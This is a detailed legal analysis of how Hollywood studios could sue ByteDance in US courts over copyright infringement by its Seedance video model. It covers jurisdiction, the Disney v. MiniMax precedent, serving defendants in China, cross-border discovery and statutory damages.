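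Wiley's example is *Lang Van v. VNG* (2022). Lang Van, a Californian producer of Vietnamese music, sued a company in Vietnam whose website and app offered its recordings. VNG had no office or staff in the United States. But it had released the app in English through the American app stores, where users downloaded it more than 320,000 times, and it had negotiated with American record companies, including Lang Van. It had also chosen not to block most of its music outside Vietnam. The Ninth Circuit held that these contacts together were enough, even if no single one would have been. The TMCA's *Influenced by Social Media Marketing* describes an earlier case in which the court applied the rule to a foreign skincare brand that promoted itself on social media.

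*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2025, may extend the rule further. The Court let American victims of attacks abroad sue the organization in the United States under a law Congress had written for such cases. It held that the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government, restricts federal courts less than the Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states. Rule 4(k)(2) depends on the Fifth Amendment, so a studio could argue that weaker contacts are now enough. But the Court gave weight to Congress's decision to open the courts to those plaintiffs, and Congress has passed no similar law for copyright owners, so a careful plaintiff would still try to show substantial contacts.

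### When a website is aimed at Americans

In copyright cases, the Ninth Circuit asks whether the defendant "purposefully directed" its conduct at the forum, which under Rule 4(k)(2) is the United States as a whole. The defendant must have committed an intentional act, expressly aimed it at the forum, and caused harm that it knew was likely to occur there. The claim must also relate to that conduct, and the defendant can defeat jurisdiction by showing that it would be unreasonable.

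Most online cases depend on whether the defendant expressly aimed its conduct at the United States, because almost anyone can open a public website. Loeb & Loeb's *Will Co., Ltd. v. Lee* describes a 2022 Ninth Circuit ruling on this question. Will Co., a Japanese producer of adult films, sued the foreign owners of ThisAV.com, a video site run from Hong Kong, for hosting its films. The trial judge dismissed the case because most of the site's viewers were outside the United States. The Ninth Circuit reversed, finding that the owners had both profited from American viewers, by selling advertising space, and actively appealed to them. The court called whether they had actively appealed to Americans a "closer question". It relied on the owners' decisions to host the site in Utah, pay for a content delivery network in North America (servers that store copies close to viewers so that pages load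 faster), and publish legal information of use almost exclusively to Americans. The harm in the United States was foreseeable because the site had received 1.3 million visits from there.

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) made express aiming easier to prove. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought sportswear online with his iPhone. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, put tracking software on his phone and built a profile from his data. Shopify replied that it ran the same platform for shops everywhere and had not singled out California. Some earlier Ninth Circuit decisions supported that defense by requiring "differential targeting", meaning the defendant had to favor the forum over other places. An eleven-judge panel dropped the requirement, so a company that knowingly deals with a device in California cannot avoid the state's courts by pointing out that it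 has similar customers elsewhere. ByteDance would have the same difficulty if it argued that Seedance is a global product with no special connection to the United States.

To establish jurisdiction over ByteDance, a studio has to show what the company did toward the United States. Harm to Hollywood is not enough by itself, even if ByteDance knew that the studio owned the copyright. In *Axiom Foods v. Acerchem* (2017), a British company emailed a newsletter containing a Californian supplier's logos to a list with few recipients in California. The Ninth Circuit held that infringing a copyright while knowing where its owner is based does not give the owner's home court jurisdiction.

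### The studios' case against MiniMax

The closest precedent for a lawsuit over Seedance is the case against Hailuo AI, a Chinese image and video generator. Three MPA members, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, sued its makers in federal court in Los Angeles on 16 September 2025. David Singer, who later wrote Disney's letter to ByteDance, was one of the studios' lawyers. In Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), the studios alleged that the developer had trained Hailuo on their works and that a simple text prompt for Darth Vader, Wonder Woman or the Minions returned a downloadable picture or video of the character. The developer advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used characters such as the Joker and Spider-Man in its promotions. The studios had asked it to stop. They pointed out that it already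 filtered violence and nudity, so it could have filtered their characters too.

The complaint named three defendants: MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT) and a Singapore company, Nanonoble. SXJT is the Chinese business behind the model. Nanonoble was listed as the developer of the Hailuo app in Apple's store and received the subscription payments. AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax* (2026) describes "MiniMax" as only a brand name, and a brand cannot be a defendant. The studios had anticipated this by pleading, as an alternative, that MiniMax was a division of SXJT or a name it did business under. As long as SXJT remained in the case, losing MiniMax as a separate defendant would do them little harm.

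The studios invoked Rule 4(k)(2) to establish jurisdiction and listed the developer's connections to the United States. Customers there downloaded the app from Apple and Google and paid in dollars through Stripe, a payment company in San Francisco. Cloudflare, another San Francisco company, allegedly stored copies of the generated videos on servers near American viewers, which resembles the delivery network in *Will Co.* Hailuo's terms of service named US federal courts or Singapore's courts as the place for lawsuits. The developer had advertised to Americans on social media and held a meetup with a Californian AI company. SXJT had applied to register MINIMAX as a US trademark, and Nanonoble had applied to register HAILUO.

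The judge threatened to dismiss the case over a delay in serving the defendants, as Levy (2025) reported in *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. The defendants responded in April 2026. They called the studios' case "entirely artificial", according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*. The two companies emphasized different defenses. MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026) reports that the Chinese company denied that the court had jurisdiction over it, while Nanonoble argued that registering a film does not give the studio a copyright in each character. This difference makes sense because Nanonoble, the company in Singapore, had its name on the app and took the payments.

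Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected all of their arguments on 22 May 2026. On jurisdiction, he relied on the application to register MINIMAX, which, according to Loeb & Loeb, he held was a prima facie showing of contacts with the United States as a whole. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) also identifies SXJT's trademark filings as the basis for jurisdiction. The parties had submitted conflicting evidence about SXJT, which the judge wrote that he had to resolve "in Plaintiffs’ favor at this stage" (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026).

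A trademark application is useful evidence because the foreign company files it in its own name. SXJT could say that Nanonoble sold the app, but SXJT itself had told the US government that it intended to offer AI services under the name in the United States. The application is still a narrow basis for jurisdiction. Applying for a trademark does not infringe copyright, and SXJT can argue that the studios' claims arise from the videos rather than the application. The studios' other evidence may therefore matter more if SXJT raises the objection again at trial or on appeal. Blumenfeld's decision also does not bind other judges.

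On the copyright claims, the judge made four rulings that would help a studio suing ByteDance:

- **Characters.** Blumenfeld followed *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit had protected the Batmobile, and found that the studios had identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for copyright.
- **Training.** The studios had plausibly alleged that the defendants infringed their copyrights by training Hailuo on their works.
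- **Outputs.** The studios' lawyers had generated sample pictures themselves, and the judge accepted these as plausible evidence that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". He included one of R2-D2 and C-3PO in his order, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* notes.
- **Inducement.** The defendants had used the characters in advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram and had paid Instagram users to promote Hailuo with them. The judge held that this was enough to plead that they had encouraged customers to infringe.

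The ruling on inducement came two months after the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox v. Sony*, so it shows that advertising can still support an inducement claim. Netflix makes a similar allegation, that official ByteDance accounts promoted *Bridgerton*-style videos. The ruling on outputs is less secure because a studio does not infringe its own copyright, so the defendants can argue that pictures its lawyers made prove only what Hailuo can do. At trial the studios would want evidence of what ordinary customers in the United States generated.

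Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that the judge refused in May to dismiss the case. He did not find that anyone had infringed, and the defendants can still argue fair use. That ruling is the last reported decision in the case, and no settlement or judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### ByteDance's presence in the United States

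In February, some commentators doubted that a US lawsuit against ByteDance would achieve anything. The copyright lawyer Andres Guadamuz argued that the company no longer had a known US presence after its forced exit from the country, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters*. He wrote that ByteDance could technically be sued but could just ignore the case.

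His statement about ByteDance's presence, as reported, is too broad. ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's US app in January 2026, but it kept a minority stake and the app's US advertising and shopping business. ByteDance Inc. has also remained active in courts in California. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion* (2026) contested the YouTube creators' suit over MagicVideo. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Yintao Yu v. Shuyi (Selene) Gao* (2026) listed ByteDance Inc. as a defendant that had brought counterclaims.

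Guadamuz's doubt is stronger for the companies that made Seedance. ByteDance Inc.'s presence in California does not automatically give a court power over its parent. The Ninth Circuit treats two companies as one only if they are so closely merged that treating them as separate would produce fraud or injustice. In *Ranza v. Nike* (2015), it refused to do so for Nike and its Dutch subsidiary, even though Nike was heavily involved in the subsidiary's business.

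In two rulings from January 2026, US courts dismissed a Chinese parent company but let the case continue against other defendants. The fast-fashion company Shein had sued its rival Temu and Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, claiming that Temu acted as PDD's agent. Bloomberg Law's *Temu Narrows Shein’s IP-Theft Suit as Parent Dismissed* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed PDD because Shein had alleged no facts to support that claim, while Temu stayed in the case. The same week, a judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the Chinese parent of the Wanhua chemical group from a long-running antitrust case, according to Vinson & Elkins' *A Major U.S. Jurisdictional Victory Secured for Chinese Parent* (2026). Neither court is in the Ninth Circuit, but Chinese defendants contest personal jurisdiction there too, as the robot-vacuum makers did in *Cadence v. Yunjing* (2026). A studio that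 sued ByteDance Ltd. could expect the same objection.

### What happened when Meishe sued ByteDance Ltd.

A copyright owner has already brought ByteDance Ltd. into an American court. In May 2021, Beijing Meishe, the Chinese company that accused ByteDance of using its video-editing code, sued ByteDance Ltd., ByteDance Inc., TikTok Inc. and the Singapore company TikTok Pte. Ltd. in Waco, Texas. It alleged that ByteDance Ltd. had offices in the United States and controlled TikTok there through its subsidiaries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California assumed those allegations were true when it let the copyright claim proceed in *Beijing Meishe Network Technology Co., Ltd. v. TikTok Inc. et al* (2024).

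The defendants in *In re TikTok, Incorporated*, including ByteDance Ltd., asked to move the case from Texas to northern California. They had a 300-person business office in Austin, but the engineers who had helped put the disputed feature into TikTok worked mostly in Mountain View, California. Federal law allows a transfer to a court where the case "might have been brought", which normally requires that court to have jurisdiction over every defendant. Judge Smith (2023) recorded that all the parties agreed northern California met this condition, and the federal appeals court for Texas ordered the transfer.

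ByteDance Ltd. had therefore accepted that a California court could hear a copyright claim against it. That concession would help a studio's argument, but it would not bind ByteDance in a case over Seedance. Specific jurisdiction depends on the claim, and Meishe's was about TikTok, an app with a huge American audience and engineers in California. ByteDance could argue that Seedance was a different product, made by different people in a different country. It also had a tactical reason to accept jurisdiction in California in 2023, because it wanted the case moved out of Texas.

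Meishe got the parent company, ByteDance Ltd., into court but lost against it. In *Beijing Meishe Network Technology Co., Ltd. v. TikTok Inc*, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the employee who allegedly brought the code had worked for two other ByteDance companies in Beijing, while the leader of his group worked for ByteDance Inc. Meishe argued that ByteDance Ltd. was vicariously liable because it owned and controlled the others. Illston ruled for ByteDance Ltd. on 2 September 2025 because Meishe had offered no facts to show that this holding company directly controlled what its subsidiaries did, not because the court lacked jurisdiction.

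A jury in San Francisco was due to hear the claims against the remaining defendants in October. The parties filed a notice of settlement on 26 September and the court canceled the trial the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Video Tech Copyright Suit One Month Before Trial* (2025). The amount at stake was $845 million, according to the headline of *TikTok, Chinese Co. Resolve $845M IP Fight Before Trial* (Kim, 2025), but the reports do not include the settlement amount. *China's Supreme Court Orders ByteDance to Pay USD11 Million to Meishe* (Lv, 2025) reports that Meishe had also sued in China, where the Supreme People's Court awarded it 82.7 million yuan (about $11.3 million).

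ByteDance litigated the American case for more than four years and settled shortly before trial. It was therefore willing to defend a lawsuit in the United States, although it had far more to lose there in those years than it did after the TikTok deal. For a studio, the case also shows the risk of suing only the parent company. The employees who built Seedance probably work for one of the group's operating companies, in Beijing or elsewhere, and that company would need to be a defendant too.

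### Before and after Seedance reached American customers

The studios would have had a weak argument for jurisdiction over Seedance's developer when they sent their letters, because ByteDance then offered the model only in China. In *Lang Van*, the Ninth Circuit had counted VNG's failure to block foreign users against it, so ByteDance could have cited its restriction as evidence that it was not targeting Americans. Most of the clips that Americans saw came from users on social media. Under *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the defendant itself must create the connection to the forum, so a post on X by an unrelated user does not count.

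The promotion that Netflix complained about is again the best exception. If ByteDance posted *Bridgerton*-style videos from its own accounts to attract American customers, those posts would be its own contacts with the United States, and a claim over them would arise directly from those contacts. A court would want to know who ran the accounts and who the posts were aimed at. An English-language post that Americans can see is weaker evidence of targeting them than an advertisement ByteDance paid to show them.

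The position changed in the spring, when CapCut offered Seedance to paying users in the United States. ByteDance introduced the model in selected countries, so including the United States was a deliberate choice. The public record then came to resemble the studios' allegations against MiniMax:

| Connection | Alleged against MiniMax | Public record on ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| US app stores | Hailuo app, with Nanonoble as developer | CapCut, with Bytedance Pte. Ltd. as developer |
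| American customers | Subscriptions and credits paid for in dollars | Paying CapCut users since spring 2026 |
| Advertising | The studios' characters in social media promotions | *Bridgerton*-style posts from official accounts, according to Netflix |
| US trademark filings | MINIMAX by SXJT, HAILUO by Nanonoble | None mentioned in reports of the studios' letters |
| Servers | Copies of videos on Cloudflare servers near American viewers | Locations not disclosed |
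| US subsidiary | None named | ByteDance Inc. in California |

Jurisdiction over Bytedance Pte. Ltd. should be fairly easy to establish for an output claim over clips that Americans made in CapCut. The company's role resembles Nanonoble's, and *Briskin* removes the defense that CapCut treats Americans like everyone else. Jurisdiction over the Beijing company that developed the model is harder to establish, since it could say that it merely supplied technology to an affiliate. Given the MiniMax ruling, a studio could search the US trademark register for SEEDANCE, DREAMINA and CAPCUT to see which ByteDance company filed each application. Evidence that the Beijing company runs the servers that process American prompts would be stronger still. A studio could also ask the judge for limited access to ByteDance's records on this point, as the Ninth Circuit allowed in an earlier round of *Lang Van*.

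The training claim raises a separate difficulty, because a plaintiff needs jurisdiction for each claim. If ByteDance trained Seedance in China before any American could use it, the training did not arise from the later sales through CapCut. But the Supreme Court held in *Ford v. Montana* (2021) that courts may have jurisdiction over claims that "relate to" the defendant's contacts without arising from them, and a studio could argue that training and selling the same model are related closely enough. In the Ninth Circuit, under *Action Embroidery v. Atlantic Embroidery* (2004), a court with jurisdiction over a defendant for one claim may also hear another that rests on the same core of facts. A judge could use either approach to hear the training claim together with the output claim, but the training claim would still fail if the training was done entirely in China, because US copyright law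 does not cover it.

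## Delivering the lawsuit and getting evidence from China

A court cannot bind a company until the plaintiff has formally delivered the lawsuit to it, even if the company has many American customers. This step, called service of process, can take a day when the defendant has an office in California. When the defendant has a known address in mainland China, a studio normally has to follow the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty that both the US and China have joined. Each member country names a central authority, which receives lawsuits from abroad and arranges their delivery.

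### The route through China's courts

The studio first needs the defendant's registered Chinese name and current address. A company's English name is often only a trade name, and an outdated address is a common cause of failed service, according to *Hague Service in China*, a guide by Harris Sliwoski, a law firm that handles these requests. The studio must then translate every document into Chinese. This can be a lot of work, as the studios' complaint against MiniMax is 119 pages long.

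The request goes to the Ministry of Justice in Beijing with a standard form and a fee of $95 per recipient. According to its *The Most Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, the ministry checks the papers and forwards them to the Supreme People's Court, which passes them down through a provincial high court and an intermediate court to a local court. An officer of the local court delivers them to the defendant. Proof of delivery returns by the same route, and the ministry issues a certificate that the studio can file in the United States.

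The ministry estimates that the whole process takes four to six months. HCCH's *China*, a page by the organization that administers the treaty, gives about six months. Harris Sliwoski has seen requests take more than twelve months. In a trademark and contract case in northern California, a plaintiff sent its papers to Beijing in December 2021 and still had no certificate more than six months later, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Serving Chinese Defendants*.

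If a defendant refuses the papers, the local court may still be able to complete service in another way under Chinese law. Article 15 of the Convention also lets an American judge enter judgment without a certificate if at least six months have passed and the plaintiff has made reasonable efforts to get one. But a Chinese court may refuse to enforce a default judgment (one against a defendant who never appeared) if it finds that the defendant was not lawfully summoned.

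Article 10 allows faster methods, including service by post, unless the destination country objects. China has objected to all of them. Its Ministry of Justice calls postal service from abroad "opposed and invalid" and encourages anyone who receives a foreign lawsuit that way to report it.

### Why email is not a shortcut

For years, many American judges let plaintiffs avoid this procedure by emailing Chinese defendants. In 2021, Smart Study, the South Korean company behind "Baby Shark", served 58 Chinese companies by email after accusing them of selling counterfeits. The New York judge later entered default judgment against 49 defendants whose physical addresses Smart Study could not find, but refused it against two whose addresses the company knew. On 18 December 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld that refusal. *Smart Study* was the first published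 appeals ruling on the question, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants*.

Rule 4(f)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge approve other ways of serving a defendant abroad unless an international agreement prohibits them. The Second Circuit held that the Hague Service Convention allows only the methods it provides for, and the Convention does not mention email. Because China has objected to service through the "postal channels" in Article 10, the court did not need to decide whether email counts as one.

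Smart Study also relied on a rule that allows service by methods the foreign country uses in its own courts. Chinese courts have wide discretion to serve people electronically, as Wagner (2022) explained in *Declaration of Wagner*, an expert opinion on Chinese law. The Second Circuit rejected the argument because the rule applies only when no treaty specifies how to serve the defendant.

The Seventh Circuit reached the same conclusion on 29 May 2026 in *Kangol LLC v. Hangzhou Chuanyue Silk Import & Export Co., Ltd*. Kangol, a hat company, had emailed its lawsuit to a Chinese online seller, won a default judgment and collected part of the money from the seller's Amazon account. The court held that the Convention prohibits email service in China, even though the seller had known about the case and spent months negotiating a settlement. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether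 Kangol had known the seller's address. If Kangol had, the judgment may be void.

The Seventh Circuit cited only the Second and Third Circuits as having ruled on whether the Convention is exclusive. In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), the Ninth Circuit approved email service on a company in Costa Rica, but Costa Rica did not then belong to the Convention. A trial judge in Washington State, which is in the Ninth Circuit, followed *Smart Study* in *Lojek v. Henan Ocean Power* in February 2026. According to Reed Smith's *After Smart Study* (2026), the *Lojek* plaintiffs had the defendants' addresses and mainly wanted to avoid the cost and delay of serving them under the Convention.

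Other judges have allowed service by email in 2026, for reasons that would rarely help a studio. In *Global Brother v. Zhuliang*, the Chinese authorities reported that the defendant's address did not exist, so the Convention did not apply. A studio could not claim that it was unable to find ByteDance. In *Fox v. Media Deportes*, a judge in New York upheld email service on a Mexican broadcaster for a temporary restraining order and contempt sanctions, because the Convention allows provisional measures in urgent cases. A studio could use *Fox* to seek an emergency order against a mainland company, but months of letters and negotiations would make the urgency harder to prove.

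Supporters of email service argue that China never objected to email specifically. Winston & Strawn's *No Time for Cat and Mouse Games* describes a Florida judge who accepted this argument. Rights holders also complain that service can be slow and costly. Mondaq's *When Knockoffs Arrive Overnight but Justice Takes Years* gives the example of the toy company Spin Master's suit against seven China-based defendants. Letters Blogatory's *The Second Circuit closes the door on service by email in China* calls such problems "often overstated", although its author had argued for years against allowing email service in China.

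The appeals courts have the better reading of the treaty. Two of its articles let countries permit additional methods of service, and those articles would be pointless if plaintiffs could already use any method the treaty does not mention. The complaint about cost is also weaker for a Hollywood studio suing one large company than for a toy maker pursuing dozens of small sellers.

### How the MiniMax defendants came to court

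The studios suing the makers of Hailuo AI faced these delays after they filed their case on 16 September 2025. On 19 December, Judge Blumenfeld noted that more than 90 days had passed without proof of service. He gave the studios until 29 December to explain why he should not dismiss the case. They replied on 24 December that the 90-day deadline did not apply to defendants in China and Singapore. Specialists had told them that service could take 8 to 24 months, Levy reported.

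The studios were still trying to serve MiniMax under the Hague Convention on 12 February 2026, the day ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeking service of complaint v. China-based MiniMax via Hague Convention* (2026). The judge had scheduled a status conference for 8 May.

By 3 March, the defendants' American law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had solved the problem by agreeing to accept the lawsuit for MiniMax and the companies in Shanghai and Singapore. *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that both sides asked the judge to treat delivery to the firm as sufficient, and that the defendants agreed to respond by 24 April. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the grounds, their motions to dismiss, which were public by 10 April, did not contest service, so the defendants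 gave up that objection. Blumenfeld denied the motions on 22 May, including the challenge to jurisdiction.

The studios therefore got their first major ruling eight months after suing. If they had relied on the Chinese authorities to deliver the complaint, it might not even have arrived by then. Delivery to lawyers in the United States avoids the Convention because the papers don't have to go abroad. But it depended on the defendants' cooperation, and Reed Smith warns that *Smart Study* gives foreign companies more reason to refuse. As of March, the plaintiff in another copyright case had still not served the defendant, the Chinese company Kunlun.

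### Which ByteDance companies are easier to serve

ByteDance Inc. can be served in the United States. The YouTube creators who sued it over the MagicVideo model served it at its office in Sacramento. But ByteDance Inc. may not have built Seedance 2.0, and it could object, as it did in the creators' case, that nothing shows it committed the alleged acts itself.

A plaintiff can also serve ByteDance Ltd., the parent company, without using China's central authority, because its registered address is in the Cayman Islands. In *Puris v. TikTok*, an employment discrimination case in New York, the plaintiff served ByteDance Ltd. there, according to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day*. She later added two defendants, the mainland company Douyin and a manager named Lidong Zhang. TikTok's lawyer agreed to accept service for every defendant in exchange for 90 more days to respond, but had never communicated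 directly with Douyin or Zhang. In 2024 the judge held that the lawyer had no authority to act for them and dismissed the claims against them, though Puris could try to serve them again. A studio that reached a similar agreement with ByteDance's lawyers would need proof that each company had authorized it.

Another possible route is to serve a foreign company through its American subsidiary, as the plaintiff did with the German carmaker Volkswagen in *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988). Illinois law treated the subsidiary as Volkswagen's agent for receiving lawsuits, even though Volkswagen had never appointed it for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention did not apply because service was complete inside the United States.

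Whether a subsidiary counts as an agent depends mainly on state law, and California's is fairly generous to plaintiffs. In *Yamaha v. Superior Court* (2009), a state appeals court let a plaintiff serve a Japanese manufacturer through its American subsidiary. California courts consider whether the American company gives the foreign one much the same business advantages as having its own office in the state, and whether it is likely to pass the lawsuit on. That reasoning could cover a ByteDance company whose products ByteDance Inc. helps sell or run in California, but probably not a Beijing company that merely belongs to the same group. Serving the subsidiary also fails if state law requires the plaintiff to send papers abroad to complete service, because the Convention then applies.

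A judge may allow other forms of service inside the United States. In *Ke v. BIMI Holdings Inc* (Clarke, 2025), the court let a plaintiff serve an individual defendant through a company's registered agent in Delaware. In the Northern District of California's *Products and Ventures International v. Axus Stationary (Shanghai) Ltd. et al*, a plaintiff that had spent eleven months trying to serve defendants in China asked to serve them through the law firm Hogan Lovells instead. For ByteDance, the obvious choice would be its American lawyers. Even after service, the studio would still have to establish jurisdiction and liability for each company.

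### Evidence stored in China

Once a case gets past a motion to dismiss, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. A studio needs relatively little evidence from China for the output claim, since it can seek records of American customers from app stores and payment companies in the United States. The training claim depends much more on ByteDance's internal records.

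A US court's subpoena "has no independent compulsory force inside mainland China" (Harris, 2026, *Can You Subpoena a Chinese Company?*). The court can order a defendant to produce documents held in China and punish it for refusing, but it has little power over a mainland company that is not a party to the case. This gives a studio another reason to sue the company that trained Seedance. ByteDance Inc. would have to hand over only documents it controls, which in the Ninth Circuit means documents it has a legal right to obtain on demand. A subsidiary does not normally have that right over its parent's files.

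Midpage's *Sun Group U.S.A* summarizes a case in which the Chinese train maker CRRC argued that Chinese law prevented it from producing documents kept in China. The court accepted that reading of the law but ordered CRRC to produce electronic files it could open from the United States. If ByteDance employees in San Jose can open Seedance's training records, a studio could argue that ByteDance must produce them too.

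Three sets of Chinese rules make it risky for a company to send evidence abroad:

- **Data Security Law.** Article 36 prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. "Data" covers most documents and electronic records but not witness testimony, according to CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025). Training datasets would almost certainly count.
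- **Personal Information Protection Law.** Article 41 imposes the same approval requirement on personal information. It would matter most for records of what individual users typed or uploaded.
- **State Council regulations on foreign-related intellectual property disputes.** These have applied since 1 May 2025 and restrict the provision of evidence outside mainland China, according to Mok (2025), in *State Council, Provisions for Handling Foreign-Related Intellectual Property Disputes*.

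The State Council's regulations consolidate existing legal powers, as the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun notes in *China consolidates legal instruments for IP dispute settlement* (2025), so they may have changed less than their timing suggests. But they also authorize countermeasures against those who use IP disputes as an excuse "to contain and suppress China", as China IP Law Update translates the text in *Regulations of the State Council on the Settlement of Foreign-Related Intellectual Property* (2025). An ordinary copyright suit by a studio does not obviously fit that description, but Chinese officials have considerable room to interpret it, and some studios have important business in China.

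The official way to obtain evidence from China is the Hague Evidence Convention, a separate treaty under which an American court sends a request to China's central authority. Article 23 lets countries refuse American-style requests for documents before trial, and most members have limited them in some way, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Transnational Discovery*. China accepts such requests only for clearly listed documents that are directly and closely connected to the case. A studio that does not know how ByteDance assembled its dataset would struggle to write such a list.

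### How American judges weigh Chinese law

In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts do not have to use the Evidence Convention and can order a party before them to produce evidence even if foreign law prohibits it. The victims of a plane crash in Iowa had sought documents from two French manufacturers, which replied that French law prohibited them from complying.

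The judge has to weigh the importance of the evidence, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether the plaintiff could get it elsewhere, and the interests of both countries. The importance of the evidence and the lack of other sources would favor a studio that asked for Seedance's training records. The records' likely origin in China would favor ByteDance. A request for a list of the films in the dataset, or a search of the dataset for named titles, would have a better chance than a demand for every file.

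The Ninth Circuit applied this test to a Chinese company in *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992). The company, Beijing Ever Bright, had refused to disclose its assets to a creditor, arguing that Chinese secrecy law prohibited it. The court also considered the hardship to the company and whether an order was likely to produce the information. It upheld the disclosure order and a fine of $10,000 a day, even though it accepted that the company might face punishment in China.

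A more recent case shows that judges give Chinese law some weight. Investors who sued the ride-hailing company DiDi wanted to know about its dealings with Chinese officials. In January 2025, Judge Kaplan of the federal court in Manhattan ordered DiDi to give testimony. According to HaystackID's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*, he rejected a written question about meetings on matters such as national security and state secrets, but required DiDi to answer one about government inquiries into its data practices, even though he thought Chinese law probably prohibited both answers. A list of copied films seems much less sensitive than either subject.

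Some judges have avoided the conflict by reading Chinese law narrowly. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), another case brought by the Californian chip-design software company, a judge in San Francisco ordered a Chinese company to bring computers to the United States for inspection. He relied on an exception in the privacy law for handling data "necessary to fulfill statutory duties". Other courts have held that the Data Security Law does not apply because the request comes from the opposing party rather than the court. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China’s Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues that the privacy-law exception removes the need for an individual's consent but not for government approval under Article 41, and that the distinction between a party's request and a court's "seems weak". ByteDance would therefore have a serious argument that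 Chinese law prohibits disclosure. Under *Aérospatiale*, however, a US court could still order disclosure even if it accepted that argument.

ByteDance's companies have faced such orders before. In the Meishe case, a court-appointed official ordered TikTok to provide source code and financial and usage data (Moreno, 2024, *TikTok Told To Provide Source Code In Trade Secrets Case*). The order included data on the foreign distribution of TikTok's apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Accuses Chinese Firm of Lying, Wants Copyright Case Nixed*. This suggests that a judge would not treat a model's technical records as off limits merely because they are valuable and confidential.

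### If ByteDance withheld the evidence

If a party disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37 lets the judge fine it, treat disputed facts as proved, bar it from using certain evidence or defenses, or enter judgment against it. Treating facts as proved may help a studio most. If ByteDance defied an order to reveal its training data, the judge could tell the jury to accept that particular films were in it, and the studio would no longer need to infer this from what the model can generate.

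A US court needs more than a conflict with foreign law to impose the harshest penalties for withholding evidence. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed the case of a Swiss company that had tried in good faith to hand over bank records but was prevented by Swiss law. ByteDance could protect itself in the same way by asking the Chinese authorities for approval and offering substitutes, such as a summary of the dataset or an inspection by a neutral expert.

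Withholding everything would also hurt ByteDance's defense. Its best answer to the training claim is that all the copying took place in China, where US copyright law does not apply. To prove that, it would need records or witnesses that show where the films came from and where the servers were. A judge would be unlikely to let it present the records that support its account while using Chinese law to withhold the rest.

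## Damages, injunctions and collecting on a US judgment

A studio that won in a US court could get damages from ByteDance and an order to stop infringing. The damages might matter little to a company as large as ByteDance, because copyright law caps statutory damages, the most convenient form, at a fixed sum per film or episode. An order that kept infringing clips away from American customers could affect its business more. The studio's ability to enforce either remedy would depend on which ByteDance company lost the case and where that company keeps its assets.

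### How a court would calculate the money

A copyright owner can choose between two measures of damages at any time before final judgment (Sprigman, 2022). The first is the owner's actual losses plus the infringer's related profits. The second is statutory damages, which a court sets within a fixed range without proof of loss.

A studio would have trouble proving that a 15-second clip cost it ticket sales or subscribers. It could instead claim the fee that a willing licensee would have paid for its characters. To recover ByteDance's profits, the studio has to prove only the company's gross revenue from the infringement. ByteDance then has to prove its costs and how much of the revenue came from something else. A CapCut subscription also pays for ordinary editing tools, so ByteDance could attribute much of the income to those. If computing costs exceeded what Seedance earned, there might be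 no profit to recover.

Statutory damages avoid these disputes. The U.S. Code (2024) sets them at $750 to $30,000 per infringed work and lets a court award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. The studios' letters could help prove that any later infringement was willful.

Making more clips from the same work does not increase the number of awards. According to the official notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, a single infringer owes one award for each work, even if it infringed that work repeatedly. If two ByteDance companies infringed a film together, they would share liability for one award. In *Walt Disney v. Powell* (1990), a case about T-shirts, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Mickey Mouse in several poses was still one work. Disney could therefore collect one award for Mickey and one for Minnie, but not one for every design.

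Under section 412, an owner normally cannot get statutory damages or attorney's fees if the infringement began before it registered the work, although the owner of a published work has a grace period of three months after publication to register. This rule should rarely hurt a large studio, but it could bar those remedies for a title that ByteDance copied soon after release if the studio registered it late.

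The table compares possible awards with ByteDance's income. Dong, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts the group's revenue at about $120 billion for the first half of 2026, or roughly $660 million a day.

| Works infringed | Minimum, $750 each | Ordinary maximum, $30,000 each | Willful maximum, $150,000 each | Time in which ByteDance takes in the willful maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
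| 100 | $75,000 | $3 million | $15 million | About 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | $750,000 | $30 million | $150 million | About 5.4 hours |
| 10,000 | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion | About 54 hours |

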